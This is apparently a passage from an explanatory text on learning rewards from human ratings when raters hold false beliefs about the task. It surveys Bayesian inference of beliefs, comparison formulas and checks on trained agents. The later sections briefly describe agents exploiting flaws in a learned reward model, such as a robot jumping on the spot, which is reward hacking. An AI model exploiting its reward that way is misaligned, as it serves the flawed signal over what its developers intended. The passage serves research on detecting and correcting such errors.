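Suppose the highest rating is 10 and the robot in the corridor takes two steps left, away from the treasure. A rater who believes the corridor wraps round might expect each step with probability 0.9, so the predicted rating is 9. A rater who has the true map and wants the treasure might expect each step with probability 0.1, so the predicted rating is 1. If the actual rating is 9, a program that assumes the rater has the true map must infer that the rater likes something on the left. Gong and Zhang's program can instead infer that the rater has a false map.

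It weighs these explanations with Bayes' rule:

$$p(w,\Theta\mid\text{ratings})\propto p(w)\,p(\Theta)\prod_j \mathcal N\big(\gamma_j;\,\hat\gamma_j(w,\Theta),\,\sigma^2\big).$$

The terms $p(w)$ and $p(\Theta)$ describe what is plausible before any ratings arrive, and the last term measures how closely each actual rating $\gamma_j$ matches its prediction, assuming bell-shaped noise of known size. The exact answer is too complicated to compute, so the program uses simpler distributions for the weights and the beliefs and adjusts them to approximate it as closely as possible.

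Gong and Zhang tested the method on a simulated grid, with raters who confused up with down or had all four directions wrong. They also tested it in a user study where a robot's appearance misled people about its abilities. They report that the method recovered the true preferences, while methods that assume raters' beliefs are correct could infer the opposite preferences.

The method makes the strong assumptions that people plan well given their beliefs and that they rate behaviour by its resemblance to their own plan. It also requires the developer to list the relevant features in advance and know how the robot really behaves. Even Gong and Zhang's small grid has 49 positions and four actions, so the program has to infer 196 separate beliefs in addition to the reward.

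More ratings of the same kind don't solve the identification problem described earlier, because the predicted ratings depend on the reward and the beliefs only through $\pi$. When two explanations give the same $\pi$, only the prior distinguishes them. A prior that strongly favours the true map leads us to attribute odd ratings to the reward, while a looser one can lead us to attribute the person's real preferences to false beliefs.

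Extra data can separate a person's goal from their false beliefs if it comes from tasks where the goal is already known. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first learned how simulated users believed their controls worked, then used those beliefs to interpret demonstrations with an unknown goal. Standard reward learning failed on these demonstrations, but the two-step method recovered accurate rewards. For preference labels, a developer could tell raters the goal in a few practice tasks and have them steer the agent or predict where it will go. Mistakes in those tasks would reveal false beliefs, provided that the raters understand the stated goal and hold the same beliefs in the main task.

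The estimate of raters' beliefs doesn't have to be perfect. Hong and colleagues compared several grids and found that the error in the learned reward was more closely related to the gap between predicted and actual behaviour than to the error in the beliefs. A false belief about a part of the grid that hardly affects anyone's choices does little harm. Their results came from demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence that the same is true for comparisons.

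Comparisons need their own formula. Marklund and Van Roy propose one that adds the reward within a clip to the rater's estimate of the reward that will follow. In the corridor, each step gives a reward of −1. A rater who believes in the wrap-around expects two more steps after a step left from cell 3, for a total of −3, and four more after a step right, for a total of −5. Because the rater's estimate of the future explains the preference for left, the learned reward can stay at −1 for every step. An agent that has the true map and maximises this reward walks right, to the treasure.

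### Watching the trained agent

A misreading that hardly shows in the labels can become obvious in the behaviour of an agent trained on them, as when the Hopper robot jumps on the spot. Training pushes the agent towards the behaviour with the highest learned reward, and two readings of a task often differ on which behaviour that should be.

The person who wrote the task description should watch the robot, because raters who put height first will be pleased with a jumping robot and keep giving it good labels. Christiano and colleagues' system doesn't check for such errors either. It trains several reward models and sends raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. If all the raters share a misreading, the models learn it too and make similar predictions, so the system is unlikely to send those pairs to raters again.

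Strange behaviour may also mean that the agent has found a flaw in the reward model. To check this, the developer can ask raters to compare the strange behaviour with the intended one. If they prefer the intended behaviour, they understand the task, and their new labels will help correct the model. If they prefer the strange behaviour, either they have misread the task description or the description asks for the wrong thing, as it did for the walking robot that learned to run. The developer can often tell which by rereading the description while watching the clips.

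After rewriting the description, the developer has to deal with the old labels. If the tipping point is one third, as in the four-clip example, it would take more than 6,000 correct labels to outweigh 3,000 height-first ones. Deleting the old labels takes less work, as does relabeling only the pairs on which the two readings conflict. In a simulation, a program can find those pairs by checking where one robot went further and the other jumped higher.

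Starting again may not cost much. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour for 5,000 labels, at the US minimum wage. Both costs are far higher for a large chatbot, so its developers have more reason to train a small model on the first few thousand labels and inspect its answers before they pay for the rest.

Watching the agent works less well for catching false beliefs that the observer shares. If the raters and the developer all think a cliff edge is slippery, an agent that takes the long way round looks sensible to them. To test the belief, someone has to send the agent along the edge, preferably in a simulation, and see whether it falls.
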